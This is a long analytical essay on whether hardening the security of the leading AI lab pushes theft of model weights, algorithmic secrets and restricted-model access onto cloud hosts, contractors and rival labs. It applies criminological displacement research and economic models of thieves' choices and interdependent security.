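# Does securing the leading AI lab push theft to weaker targets?

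## What can be stolen from AI companies, and what displacement means

Criminologists use the word "displacement" for crime that moves to another place, time, target, method, type of offence or offender because of a security measure. Police forces worry about it when they add patrols on one street but not the next. There is a similar concern about companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services are interested in these companies' best systems, which are expensive to develop but cheap to copy. The usual advice to such companies is hardening, which means making a target more difficult, expensive or risky to attack.

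Suppose the leading lab, the company with the most capable AI models at a given time, moves every copy of its best model onto a few isolated servers, gives only a few dozen people access and logs everything those people do. These defences block a foreign intelligence service that had planned to copy the model. The service may give up, or it may try the cloud company that owns the servers, the outside firm that tested the model before release, a former engineer, or a rival lab with a slightly worse model and ordinary office security. How much the new defences help anyone beyond the lab depends on which of these the service does and what it gets.

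### Three prizes

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because they embody everything costly about a model: the computing power, the data and the research. At the time, GPT-4 had reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million to train, and Gemini Ultra had reportedly cost Google nearly $200 million. A thief avoids those costs but still needs chips and the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into). He may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. He also escapes the developer's supervision. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, many safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. The main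 natural protection is size, since frontier models take up terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to notice than a small one.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models well, have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, includes in this class new model designs, methods of cleaning training data, cheap techniques that improve a model after its main training, and ways to run it faster. Such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a lab that is one halving ahead needs half the chips for the same result. Some of the most valuable secrets are also small enough to leak through an overheard phone call, as could have happened with the attention mechanism, the central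 idea of the transformer design behind most modern language models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how much an insight matters and how easy it is to defend.

How a thief can use a stolen secret depends on his resources. Weights give him a working model at once, but he can use a training recipe only if he has chips, data and engineers. With those, the recipe can improve every model he builds. He can also sell it to someone better equipped. A state-backed laboratory with its own data centres will therefore rank weights and recipes differently from a gang with a rented server, and securing one of these secrets will not deter both groups equally.

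The remaining target is access to a restricted model, one that its developer keeps for itself or for chosen customers. The thief uses the model through somebody else's account without copying it, and loses access when the developer notices and cancels the account. Until then, he can put the model to work or collect its answers to train an imitation, which engineers call distillation. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes an existing trade in ordinary access that Google's investigators call "LLMjacking". Criminals steal the credentials a company uses for a commercial language model, then resell the access while the victim pays. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. Those accounts were for models that anyone can buy access to, so the trade is evidence that stolen access can be resold,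 but not that anyone has stolen access to a restricted model.

### Who holds them

The lab has all three prizes, but it shares each with outsiders. Weights are often stored in data centres that belong to a cloud host, and a customer that runs a model on its own premises also has a copy. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, says that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops but expects labs to end the practice.

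Outside evaluators, which test models for dangerous abilities, may have access to them before the public does. Data contractors write and grade the examples labs use to train their models. They seldom need the weights, but they can learn a good deal about what a lab is trying to teach its models and how. Chip firms supply the machines that run the models, and a buyer may have to tell its supplier something about its models to get those machines to run well. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes attacks through the equipment and services an organisation uses and through vendors that hold its information.

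Staff also know algorithmic secrets, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the risk of a leak grows with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight. They asked twenty experts about 44 ways of obtaining such secrets, and the experts rated human methods as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

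### A scale for attackers

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND therefore proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest operation that a system at that level can probably withstand.

- SL1 stops amateurs, for example a hobbyist who tries the same known trick on thousands of systems.
- SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals, for example a skilled freelance hacker who puts in a moderate effort and moves on.
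- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, for example a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, for example a state-sponsored group working through a long list of targets.
- SL5 stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states, for example an intelligence service that has made this one theft a national priority.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that getting there would probably take help from the national security community.

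Each level on the scale describes the protection of a particular asset, which matters for displacement in two ways. First, an asset is only as secure as its least protected copy. RAND points out that a thief can still get the weights from a less secure duplicate even if the main system is otherwise comprehensively defended. From SL3 upwards, RAND's benchmark therefore includes supplier security that matches the organisation's own. Second, a lab can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, think a lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its secrets if it believes thieves mainly want the weights. But thieves could start to prefer the secrets as soon as the weights become hard to steal.

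### Has anyone stolen a leading lab's weights?

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They evidently do not count leaks, since RAND had earlier pointed to leaks of a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. RAND counted at least one of the two among the best models of its day.

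In October 2026 intruders twice got into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. For a limited set of accounts, the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) lists model weights among the affected data. The intruders therefore seem to have reached model weights, but these belonged to unfinished models owned by the hosting company's customers. No confirmed theft of a leading lab's weights appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

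The clean public record is weak evidence that no theft has succeeded, since it would look the same if a competent intelligence service had stolen something. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

### The kinds of displacement

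Criminologists developed their vocabulary for displacement to describe burglars and car thieves, but it needs little adjustment to apply to theft from AI companies. René Hesseling's 1994 review of the research distinguished five types of displacement. Robert Barr and Ken Pease had already described another in 1990, in which a new offender takes up the same opportunity. For example, when police arrest one drug dealer, another may serve the same customers.

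| Type | What happens | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The thief keeps the aim but picks a different victim | Spies give up on the leading lab and copy a rival's weights |
| Tactical | The thief keeps the aim but changes the method | Hackers who can no longer get in through old software start deceiving the help desk |
| Spatial | The thief commits the same kind of crime somewhere else | A group shut out of a lab's data centre in one country tries its data centre in another |
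| Temporal | The thief commits the same crime at another time | Intruders wait for a public holiday, when fewer people watch the logs |
| Crime type | The thief turns to a different offence | A gang that cannot copy a model holds the lab's payroll records to ransom |
| Perpetrator | A different kind of offender takes over | Outside hackers fail, and an employee sells the files |

One event can fit several rows. For example, a foreign intelligence service that stops hacking the lab and instead pays one of the lab's engineers has both changed its method and brought in a new offender.

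Barr and Pease also asked whether the displaced crime does more or less harm than the crime that security prevented. Displacement is benign when the new crime does less harm, as when a thief who wanted the newest model settles for a rival's two-year-old one. It is malign when the new crime does more harm, as when a thief who would have robbed one lab breaks into a cloud host and steals the weights of three labs' models. Even complete displacement can therefore improve security if it is benign, and a little malign displacement can cancel the benefit of a good deal of hardening.

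Securing one target can also reduce crime against targets that the security measure doesn't cover, an effect Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd called diffusion of benefits. They proposed two mechanisms, deterrence and discouragement. In deterrence, offenders overestimate how far the measure reaches. Hackers who hear that the leading lab has caught several intruders may assume that its rivals use the same alarms, and avoid them too. In discouragement, offenders decide that the remaining targets are not worth the extra trouble. For example, a group that wants only the best model in the world may have no use for the third best. Diffusion and displacement can happen together, when some thieves give up and others move to weaker targets.

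### Alternative routes and substitute targets

The six types of displacement don't distinguish whose secrets the thief ends up with, which matters most for AI companies. If spies abandon the leading lab and break into another firm, that is target displacement in the table whether the firm is the lab's own cloud host or a competitor on another continent, even though the losses are very different.

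A cloud host that stores the leading lab's weights is an alternative route, meaning a weaker organisation or person through which a thief can reach the lab's own secrets. If the thief succeeds there, the lab loses as much as it would have in a direct theft, and its hardening has only made the thief spend more time and resources. A competitor is a substitute target, a different organisation with its own, usually less valuable, secrets. A thief who settles for those secrets loses the difference between the leader's technology and the competitor's. Even if every thief moves to a competitor, hardening the leader protects a great deal when that gap is wide, but much less when it is a few months.

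The remedies also differ. A lab can do a lot about alternative routes itself, because it chooses its suppliers, writes their contracts and decides what they may hold. It has no such control over competitors and somewhat less reason to care about their security, so protecting substitute targets is mostly up to governments or industry-wide agreements.

The Fireworks breaches show how an alternative route works in practice. David (2026) recounts in *Fireworks AI Breach* that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that the taxi firm Uber had built for the company, without setting off Uber's alarms. The software company Notion correctly stressed in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that its own systems were not breached, but its users' chat transcripts were also in the exposed data. Greig reports that in the later of the two incidents, the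 intruders got into Fireworks itself through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines.

Whether an organisation is an alternative route or a substitute target depends on what the thief takes from it. A cloud company may store the leader's weights on one set of servers and train its own models on another, so it could be either. A rival lab is normally a substitute target, but if it has just hired three of the leader's engineers, its notes may contain some of the leader's secrets, and a thief who took those would be using the lab as an alternative route.

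### When an incident counts as displacement

Breaches at suppliers and smaller AI firms are easy to find, but a breach is the result of better security elsewhere only if three things are true. First, security at the original target rose before the attack. Second, the same attacker switched targets, or the same demand shifted, as when a buyer who wants a lab's secrets hires different thieves. Third, the attack would otherwise have gone to the original target.

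To show displacement, researchers need to know whether the leading lab improved its security before attacks elsewhere increased, but outsiders often cannot tell when a defence was added because labs keep much of their security work confidential, for good reasons. Tracing an attacker from one victim to the next takes forensic evidence that victims rarely publish. It is hardest to know what the attacker would have done if the leading lab had not improved its security. Breaches at AI suppliers could increase because there are more suppliers or because hacking in general has become cheaper, regardless of what the leading lab did. If attacks on the leader's suppliers rise after it improves its security, while attacks on similar firms with no link to it stay level, displacement becomes the more likely explanation.

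The Fireworks breaches do not qualify as displacement by this test. There is no public sign that Uber or Notion had recently tightened its defences, or that the intruders had tried either company directly and failed. Greig describes a financially motivated group that was part of a wider wave of thefts of model access. A firm that holds data and keys for thousands of customers would attract such a group however well those customers protected themselves.

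## When a thief changes target: economic models

Outsiders can rarely find out what an intruder would have done if his first choice had been easier to rob, but they can work out what a rational intruder would do and which facts his choice would depend on. Economists describe each possible target with three numbers: p, the chance that an attempt succeeds; V, the value of success to the thief; and c, the cost of the attempt, including staff, tools and the risk of punishment. His expected payoff is p × V − c. He attacks the target with the highest expected payoff, unless he would do better by attacking nobody.

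Hardening a target lowers p, raises c or does both. If the target still offers the best payoff, the thief keeps attacking it for a lower expected payoff. If another target now pays better and is still worth attacking, he moves there, which economists call diversion. If no target is worth attacking, he gives up, and the hardening has deterred him. So if the leading lab's defences are strong enough to make him leave, the defences of the other targets determine whether he is diverted or deterred.

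### A thief with one attempt

Suppose a thief has the people and time for a single attempt and can choose among three targets. The numbers are illustrative and could be in millions of dollars. The expected loss in the last column assumes that victims lose what the thief gains.

| Target | p | V | c | Thief's payoff | Expected loss (p × V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 0.3 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
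| Contractor holding the leader's secrets | 0.25 | 100 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Trailing lab | 0.4 | 60 | 10 | 14 | 24 |

The thief first attacks the leading lab. The lab then improves its security, which cuts the chance of a successful theft, p, to 0.05 and doubles the cost of an attack, c, to 20. Attacking it now has a payoff of −15, so the thief moves to the contractor, and the expected loss falls only from 30 to 25. If the contractor matches the leader's security, he moves to the trailing lab and the expected loss is 24. If the trailing lab then cuts its p to 0.15, the payoff from attacking it is 0.15 × 60 − 10 = −1. No attack then has a positive payoff, and the expected loss falls to zero.

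The first two improvements save 5 and 1, while the trailing lab's saves 24, even though its defences are still the weakest of the three. If only the trailing lab had improved, that would have saved nothing, because the thief would have stayed with the leader. Most of the benefit comes when the last lab improves its defences, whichever lab that is.

Much of the leader's spending is wasted against this thief. If c stays at 10, the leader and the contractor are equally attractive once the leader's p falls to 0.25. Hardening to that point cuts the loss from 30 to 25, but further hardening leaves it at 25 because he attacks the contractor instead. To deter him completely, every target's p must fall below c / V. That threshold is 0.1 for the leader and the contractor and about 0.17 for the trailing lab, which can deter him with somewhat weaker security because its secrets are less valuable.

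This thief had no better option outside the AI industry. A gang that could make 16 by holding hospitals to ransom would have attacked the leader for 20, but would not attack the contractor for 15. Hardening the leader is enough to get that gang out of the AI industry, but the gang would then attack hospitals instead.

Hardening can also increase the total loss, because the thief's costs affect which target he chooses but don't reduce what the victims lose. Suppose there is also a cloud host with a p of 0.4, a V of 100 and a c of 24, perhaps because breaking in takes a long and expensive operation. Its payoff is 16, so the thief ignores it while the leader offers 20. After the leader hardens, the cloud host becomes his best target and the expected loss rises from 30 to 40. The total loss can also rise when victims lose more than the thief gains, for example if he wants one lab's weights but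 exposes three labs' files to get them.

A defender can also lower V. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) modelled a defender who first pays for finding flaws and repairing them quickly, and an attacker who then decides how hard to search. Faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely, so the attacker gains less from breaking in. This works for stolen access to a restricted model, which the developer can cancel, but hardly works for copied weights, which the thief keeps. Majumdar and Chavan also calculate the cheapest defence that deters an attack. Their model has only one target, though, so it can't be used to tell whether a deterred thief would have given up or moved to another target.

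### Attackers who can try more than once

A small gang may have only one team, but an intelligence service can run many operations at once. Suppose the service can mount any number of attacks at the same cost each, and each prize is worth as much to it whatever else it has stolen. It then attacks all three targets in the table, because all three payoffs are positive. When the leader hardens its security, the service drops that attack and continues the other two. This diverts no theft, because dropping the attack frees no capacity that the others needed and gives the service no new reason to attack them.

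This result does not hold if one success is enough for the service. The leader and the contractor hold the same secrets, and a service that has the leader's technology may not want the trailing lab's. Suppose the service attacks one target at a time and stops when it succeeds. It starts with the leader, tries the contractor if that fails (a 70% chance), and tries the trailing lab if both attempts fail (a 52.5% chance). The expected loss is 30 + 17.5 + 12.6 = 60.1. After the leader hardens, the service starts with the contractor and goes on to the trailing lab 75% of the time, so the expected loss is 25 + 18 = 43. The leader's expected loss falls by 30, but the combined expected loss of the other two rises by 12.9, or 43% of that reduction.

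Hardening the leader can also free a service to attack other labs if each additional operation costs it more than the last. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) assumes that thieves face rising costs of this kind and stop when the next break-in would cost as much as it brings in. Suppose a service's first operation costs 10 and a second one at the same time costs 25, because it has to recruit and train more hackers. It attacks the leader, for an expected gain of 30, and leaves the trailing lab alone because a gain of 24 doesn't cover the second operation. If hardening makes the leader no longer worth attacking, the service attacks the trailing lab instead, because that is now its first operation and costs only 10.

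A state with a large budget is therefore less likely than a small gang to switch targets when the leader hardens, unless skilled operators are scarce or it needs only one success. It is also harder to deter. If V is 1,000 for that state, attacking the hardened leader still has a payoff of 0.05 × 1,000 − 20 = 30, and the lab would have to cut p below 0.02 to make the attack unprofitable. The state can also try repeatedly, and fourteen independent attempts at a p of 0.05 give it a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the lab, but the lab should expect such a state to keep trying.

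The contractor therefore has reason to improve its security even without displacement, because a well-funded service may have been attacking it all along. Hardening the leader also lowers the risk from that service more than the one-attempt example suggests. If the service attacks the leader and the contractor at the same time, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.75, or 47.5%. If the leader hardens and the service gives up on it, the chance falls to 25%.

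### Visible protection and the neighbours

The discussion so far has taken the firms' security as given, but each firm chooses its own, and its choice may be bad for everyone else. Shavell traces this point to Clotfelter's *Private security and the public safety* (1978), which discussed how one potential victim's incentives can differ from those of victims as a group. In Clotfelter's model, precautions change only the chance of a theft. Shavell added their effect on how much the thief takes and considered whether thieves can see the precautions.

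Shavell models many identical households and thieves, with no police. Each household minimises its expected losses plus its spending on protection. Protection can have three effects. A safe limits what a thief takes once inside, which Shavell calls theft reduction. Iron bars on the windows send him to another house, which is diversion. If every household buys protection, theft in general pays less and thieves steal less, which is deterrence. A household counts only some of these effects when it decides how much to spend.

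| Who decides | Theft reduction | Diversion | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One household, hidden protection | Counts | None | Ignored |
| One household, visible protection | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
| All households together | Counts | None | Counts |

Let x be a household's spending on protection, a the chance that a thief enters, and s(x) the amount he takes. A household with hidden protection treats a as fixed and stops spending when −a × s′(x) = 1, the point where the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar. Households deciding together would also count −a′(x) × s(x), the gain from fewer thefts overall, so they would always spend more on hidden protection than they do separately. With visible protection, a household deciding alone counts its own gain from sending thieves elsewhere instead of the gain from fewer thefts overall. Its own gain can be larger or smaller,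 so households deciding separately may spend too much or too little.

Suppose each house has a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Window bars on one house send nearly every thief elsewhere, so they are worth almost $100 to the owner. Bars on every house only halve the number of thefts, so they are worth $50 to each owner. If bars cost $70, every owner buys them, and each ends up paying $70 for $50 of protection. No owner can safely take his bars down, because his house would then be the only unprotected one.

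For an AI company, published security audits and well-publicised arrests resemble the bars. Decoy files and internal monitoring are more like a safe, unless the company advertises them. Shavell notes that owners have a reason to advertise hidden protection, for example with an alarm sticker on a car window, because it then diverts thieves too. Protection that stays hidden can instead benefit the neighbours, as with LoJack, the concealed car tracker studied in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. In *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, van Ypersele and Hotte go further than Shavell and find that visible protection always harms others. In their model, it keeps thieves away from its owner but does not reduce what they take.

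Firms therefore have a self-interested reason to prefer security that thieves can see, and too little reason to pay for security that mainly protects others, such as securing a common supplier or sharing warnings about intruders. Simon Field, a researcher at the British Home Office, made a related argument about cars in the United States. Theft cost about $45 per car per year in 1985, and he calculated that a few hundred dollars of built-in security per car would have been worthwhile for society. But insurance premiums and public spending covered most of the cost of theft, so individual owners had little incentive to pay for that security. A data contractor has a similarly weak incentive if a leak would lead it to lose one client, while that client would lose a year's lead.

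Visible protection also has a drawback for the buyer, because thieves can take it as a sign that there is something to steal. *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information* (2012) shows that when thieves don't know who owns anything valuable, this drawback may lead victims to spend too little on protection, even when they count the benefit of diversion. A small evaluator that suddenly installs guards and isolated servers may reveal that it has an unreleased model. This matters less for the leading lab, since everyone already knows what it has.

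One of Shavell's assumptions doesn't suit AI. He counts the thieves' effort and the victims' precautions as social costs, but not the theft itself, because stolen goods change hands. When a thief copies model weights, the lab still has them, and the harm comes from what the thief or his buyers do with the copy. Shavell says that anyone who counts the stolen property as a social cost, but not the thieves' effort, should instead use the level of precaution that is best for the victims as a group. Even that level is too low if the stolen model could hurt people outside the industry.

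### Do the neighbours really suffer?

The size of the diversion effect is an empirical question, and it is difficult to measure. In *Alarming Behavior*, Collett-Schmitt found that burglary rates in American counties fell only slightly as the use of burglar alarms increased. That result could reflect a large deterrence effect nearly offset by diversion, or a small deterrence effect with hardly any diversion. To distinguish between these explanations, she used the discounts that home insurers in Illinois gave to customers with alarms. If alarms divert burglars to neighbouring homes, an insurer with many customers should offer smaller discounts, because it also covers many of those homes. The average diversion effect across 38 companies was statistically significant, although she couldn't establish it for individual companies.

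Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2019), in *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, had better data, covering the time and place of every bank robbery and every hiring of a security guard in Italy over ten years. Hiring a guard reduced a bank's chance of being robbed by 35 to 40 percent. More than half of the robberies avoided this way shifted to nearby banks without guards, and none to nearby banks with them. Uniformed guards stand outside branches during business hours, so robbers can easily tell which banks are protected. AI companies' defences are harder to inspect from outside, so securing one company should divert fewer thieves to others, though an intruder who probes several companies will learn which is easiest to break into.

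In Maheshri and Mastrobuoni's model, a tax on visible protection isn't always the right response, even if that protection harms neighbours. A guard becomes more valuable to a bank as its neighbours hire guards, because more robbers then come to the banks that have none. A bank hires a guard when the reduction in its chance of robbery, multiplied by the loss from a robbery, is greater than the guard's cost. Two similar banks may each find a guard worthwhile only if the other has one, so they could settle into both having guards or both going without. Depending on which happens, the town can have too many guards or too few.

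A tax on guards changes their price but may leave both outcomes possible. Requiring every bank to have a guard, or banning guards entirely, removes the problem. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni suggest that requiring guards could be worthwhile in some dense cities, and restricting them in sparse rural markets. In their simulations, guards were unlikely to produce a net social gain in most of Italy.

In this model, a market is the set of banks that robbers regard as substitutes. A few labs with AI models of similar quality resemble bank branches in a dense city, and a common security requirement might prevent thieves from choosing the least protected one. A lab that is far ahead has no close substitutes, so forcing a distant follower to match its security would achieve much less.

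Unequal protection can even be the better policy. Galiani, Lopez Cruz and Torrens (2016), in *Stirring Up a Hornets' Nest*, modelled a city whose police can concentrate on some neighbourhoods or spread out evenly. In an unequal city, concentrating protection maximises total welfare but widens disparities, and taxes and subsidies can compensate the people left unprotected. If the same holds for AI, a government with few security specialists might sensibly send them to the leading lab and help the other labs pay for their own. The analogy is weaker if an unprotected contractor holds the leader's secrets.

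### When one firm's breach becomes another's

In the models of diversion, one firm's security can make its neighbour less safe. But if the two firms are connected, it can also make the neighbour safer. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, recall that the bag containing it entered the baggage system in Malta and reached the aircraft at Heathrow by way of Frankfurt, and that neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow inspected it. An airline that screened all its own passengers' bags would still have been exposed to bags transferred from an airline that did not.

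Kunreuther and Heal consider two identical firms that each decide whether to buy protection. Let d be the chance that a loss starts at an unprotected firm, k the chance that an unprotected firm passes a loss to the other firm, and L the size of the loss. Protection stops losses that start at the firm that buys it, but not losses passed on by the other firm. If the other firm is protected, a firm should pay up to d × L for protection. If the other firm is unprotected, it should pay only up to d × L × (1 − k), because it may suffer the same loss anyway.

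In their example d is 0.2, k is 0.1, L is 1,000 and protection costs 185. A firm saves 200 by investing if its partner is protected, so it invests. If its partner is unprotected, it saves only 180, so it does not. Each firm pays 185 if both invest and expects to lose 280 if neither does. But neither gains by investing alone, because its expected cost would then be 285. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the firms can be stuck in the worse one. A fine of just over 5 for being unprotected would be enough to lead both to invest.

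The problem is worse on a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With ten firms and the same numbers, the most a firm should pay for protection when the other nine have none falls to about 77. For ten airlines it stays near 181, because a bomb can explode only once and may end up on any of them. As the number of unprotected machines grows without limit, the incentive to protect one's own disappears. A firm with hundreds of weakly defended suppliers that can all log in to its systems is in a similar position, except that it can refuse to connect to them. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines likewise refuse bags from carriers that don't screen them.

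They treat the chance of an attack as fixed, but note that terrorists may change it in response to security. Thieves will also respond to security. If one of two connected firms invests in protection, a thief has more reason to attack the other. That makes investment more attractive to the second firm, as with the Italian banks, but it also makes the first firm's protection less useful, because more attacks arrive through its partner. Which effect is larger depends on how easily a breach spreads, and the Fireworks breach spread easily to Uber.

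A secret can also effectively be lost only once. If a contractor has already leaked the leader's training recipe, a perfect defence at the lab no longer protects the recipe. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the theory to events that can happen only once and to firms that differ from one another.

### Which links are weakest links?

In economics, a public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. The security of a shared secret is a public good, and its level depends on how the members' efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases. Reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts under total effort, on the smallest effort under weakest link, and on the largest effort under best shot. Different cases fit different relationships between AI companies.

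| Relationship | Model that fits best | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A lab, its cloud host and an evaluator all hold the same weights | Weakest link | Improving the best-defended copy may achieve little |
| A supplier can log in to a lab's systems | Interdependent security | The lab gains less from its own defences if the supplier has none |
| Two labs have separate secrets and no common supplier | Diversion | Each may gain by sending thieves to the other |
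| Firms pool reports of intrusions | Total effort | Every report adds something |
| One firm finds and shares a fix for a flaw in common software | Best shot | The others can wait for somebody else to do it |

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested how people behave in these situations. As theory predicts, free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under best shot. A member of a weakest-link group knows that nobody else can make up for its failure. This is mildly encouraging for firms that hold the same weights, but only if they all care about keeping the weights secret. An evaluator that would lose one contract has less at stake than the lab that would lose the model, and the group's security may be no better than what the evaluator is willing to pay for. The lab may then benefit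 from paying for the evaluator's security.

The weakest-link rule also assumes that the thief knows which holder is weakest. A thief who knows this and has only one attempt will target that holder, so improving security elsewhere doesn't help. If the thief has to guess, or keeps going until every holder has been tried, each holder has a reason to improve. In the earlier example, the chance of losing the leader's secrets fell from 47.5% to 25% when the leader improved its defences, even though the contractor's didn't change.

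### What the evidence has to supply

In all these models, the benefit of securing the leading lab depends on how much of the loss prevented there reappears elsewhere. Let D be the share of blocked attacks that move to another target, and R the expected loss from a displaced attack divided by the expected loss from the original. If hardening stops all attacks on the leader, it saves 1 − D × R of the original loss. In the one-attempt example, every attack moved to the contractor, so D was 1, R was 25/30 and hardening saved a sixth of the loss. With the cloud host as the alternative, R was 40/30 and the loss rose by a third. For the Italian banks, D was a little over a half, so if robberies cost about the same everywhere, a little less than half of each guard's benefit remained.

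To estimate D, researchers need counts of attacks before and after the change, but they also need to know whether the attackers were already working on the alternative targets, whether one success would have satisfied them, and what else they could have done with their time. D will be lower for a gang that can switch to ransomware than for a spy with orders to obtain one particular model.

For an alternative route such as the contractor, R depends mainly on how often attacks succeed. For a substitute target such as the trailing lab, R also depends on the measured gap between that lab's models and the leader's. If the trailing lab's V in the table were below 25 instead of 60, the thief would not attack the lab even if it had only its original defences.

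## Policing trials and reviews of street crime

Criminologists have looked for displacement for decades, mostly by counting crimes on streets next to those the police were watching. They usually conclude that displacement is rare and that crime on neighbouring streets is at least as likely to fall as to rise. If so, D, the share of blocked attacks that move elsewhere, is usually small. The evidence is less precise than the usual summaries suggest, but the conclusion is reasonable for burglary, drug dealing and assault. It is much harder to apply to a thief who has spent months studying one company.

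### Jersey City

Most evaluations of police work treat displacement as a side issue. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, 2010) describes an experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, that made it the main subject, the first that Weisburd and his colleagues knew of. They chose one area with a high concentration of drug and violent crime and another with a great deal of street prostitution. The police worked intensively in both areas but not in the blocks around them, where displaced crime would be easiest to see. Observers watched the streets in more than 6,000 sessions of 20 minutes each. Observation has an advantage over police records, because extra officers may record more crime simply by being there.

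Drug dealing and prostitution fell in both the target areas and the surrounding blocks. The researchers asked offenders why they hadn't moved. One reason was that other offenders seemed to control the alternative places, so working there would have been dangerous. In an older study of a police crackdown in a London park, prostitutes said they stopped working because the nearest alternative area was too far away to be worth the trip. As of 2014, reviewers knew of no other evaluations that had interviewed offenders about displacement.

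Both of these trades need customers who know where to go, so a dealer who moves loses some business, while a burglar does not. The Jersey City study also measured only immediate movement to nearby streets, so it could not have distinguished a dealer who moved across town from one who quit.

### Two ways to measure it

To measure displacement, researchers need crime counts from three areas, before and after the police act. Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 60 in a treated area, A, and rise from 100 to 110 in a neighbouring area, B. They stay at 1,000 in a distant control area, C, which shows what would have happened without the police action.

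Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which divides the change in the neighbouring area by the change in the treated area, with both measured relative to the control area:

(B after / C after − B before / C before) ÷ (A after / C after − A before / C before)

In the example, the quotient is (0.11 − 0.10) ÷ (0.06 − 0.10), or −0.25. A positive quotient means that crime also fell next door, which suggests diffusion of benefits. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that some crime moved, but less than the police prevented. A quotient below −1 means that the increase next door was larger than the reduction in the treated area. The quotient makes sense only if crime in the treated area fell relative to the control area, since otherwise there is no reduction to compare with.

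The total net effect is instead a number of crimes. For each area, subtract the number of crimes that occurred from the number expected if crime had followed the control area's trend, then add the results. Here the police prevented 40 crimes in the treated area, but 10 more than expected occurred next door, so the net effect is 30 crimes prevented. If all 10 moved there from the treated area, D is 0.25. If they also did as much harm as the crimes they replaced, R is 1 and three quarters of the benefit remains.

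Both results depend heavily on the control area. If crimes there had fallen from 1,000 to 900, the expected number in each of the other areas would have been 90. The police would then have prevented 30 crimes in the treated area, and there would have been 20 extra crimes in the neighbouring area. The quotient would be −0.67 and the net effect only 10 crimes prevented, even though the crime counts in the treated and neighbouring areas were the same as before.

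The results also depend on the size of the neighbouring area researchers choose. They miss offenders who went further if it is too small, and ten extra crimes are hard to detect among thousands of others if it is too large.

### Bogotá

*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger experiment, run with the city of Bogotá in 2016. The researchers and the city selected 1,919 street segments, each a stretch of street between two intersections. They randomly assigned 756 segments to extra police patrols and 201 to better municipal services, such as street lighting and rubbish collection; 75 received both. For eight months, patrol time on the segments with extra patrols rose from 92 minutes a day to about 169. The city hired no new officers, so the extra time came from the other streets, which each lost only about a minute a day.

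Reported crime fell by 13% on streets with extra patrols and by 18% on those with better services, but neither fall was statistically significant. Together, the two programmes prevented only about 100 crimes on the treated streets. The estimated increase per street within 250 metres of them was tiny, but there were tens of thousands of such streets, so it added up to 914 extra crimes. The best estimate for the whole city was therefore a net increase of 813 crimes, or about 2%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 914 to an increase of 1,926, so the programmes may have had no effect on the total. The published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), ruled out a total reduction of more than 2%.

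Property crime and violent crime seemed to respond differently:

| Type of crime | Estimated change across the city | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Property crime | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −786 to +250 |
| Homicide and sexual assault (part of violent crime) | −60 | −159 to +43 |

None of these changes is statistically significant individually. The difference between property and violent crime has a p-value of 0.071 in the main analysis, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. Blattman and colleagues attribute the difference to motive, since a thief who still wants money will keep looking for something to steal, while someone who avoids a drunken fight on one street is unlikely to look for one on the next. They cite an experiment in India in which drunk drivers responded to police checkpoints by taking other roads.

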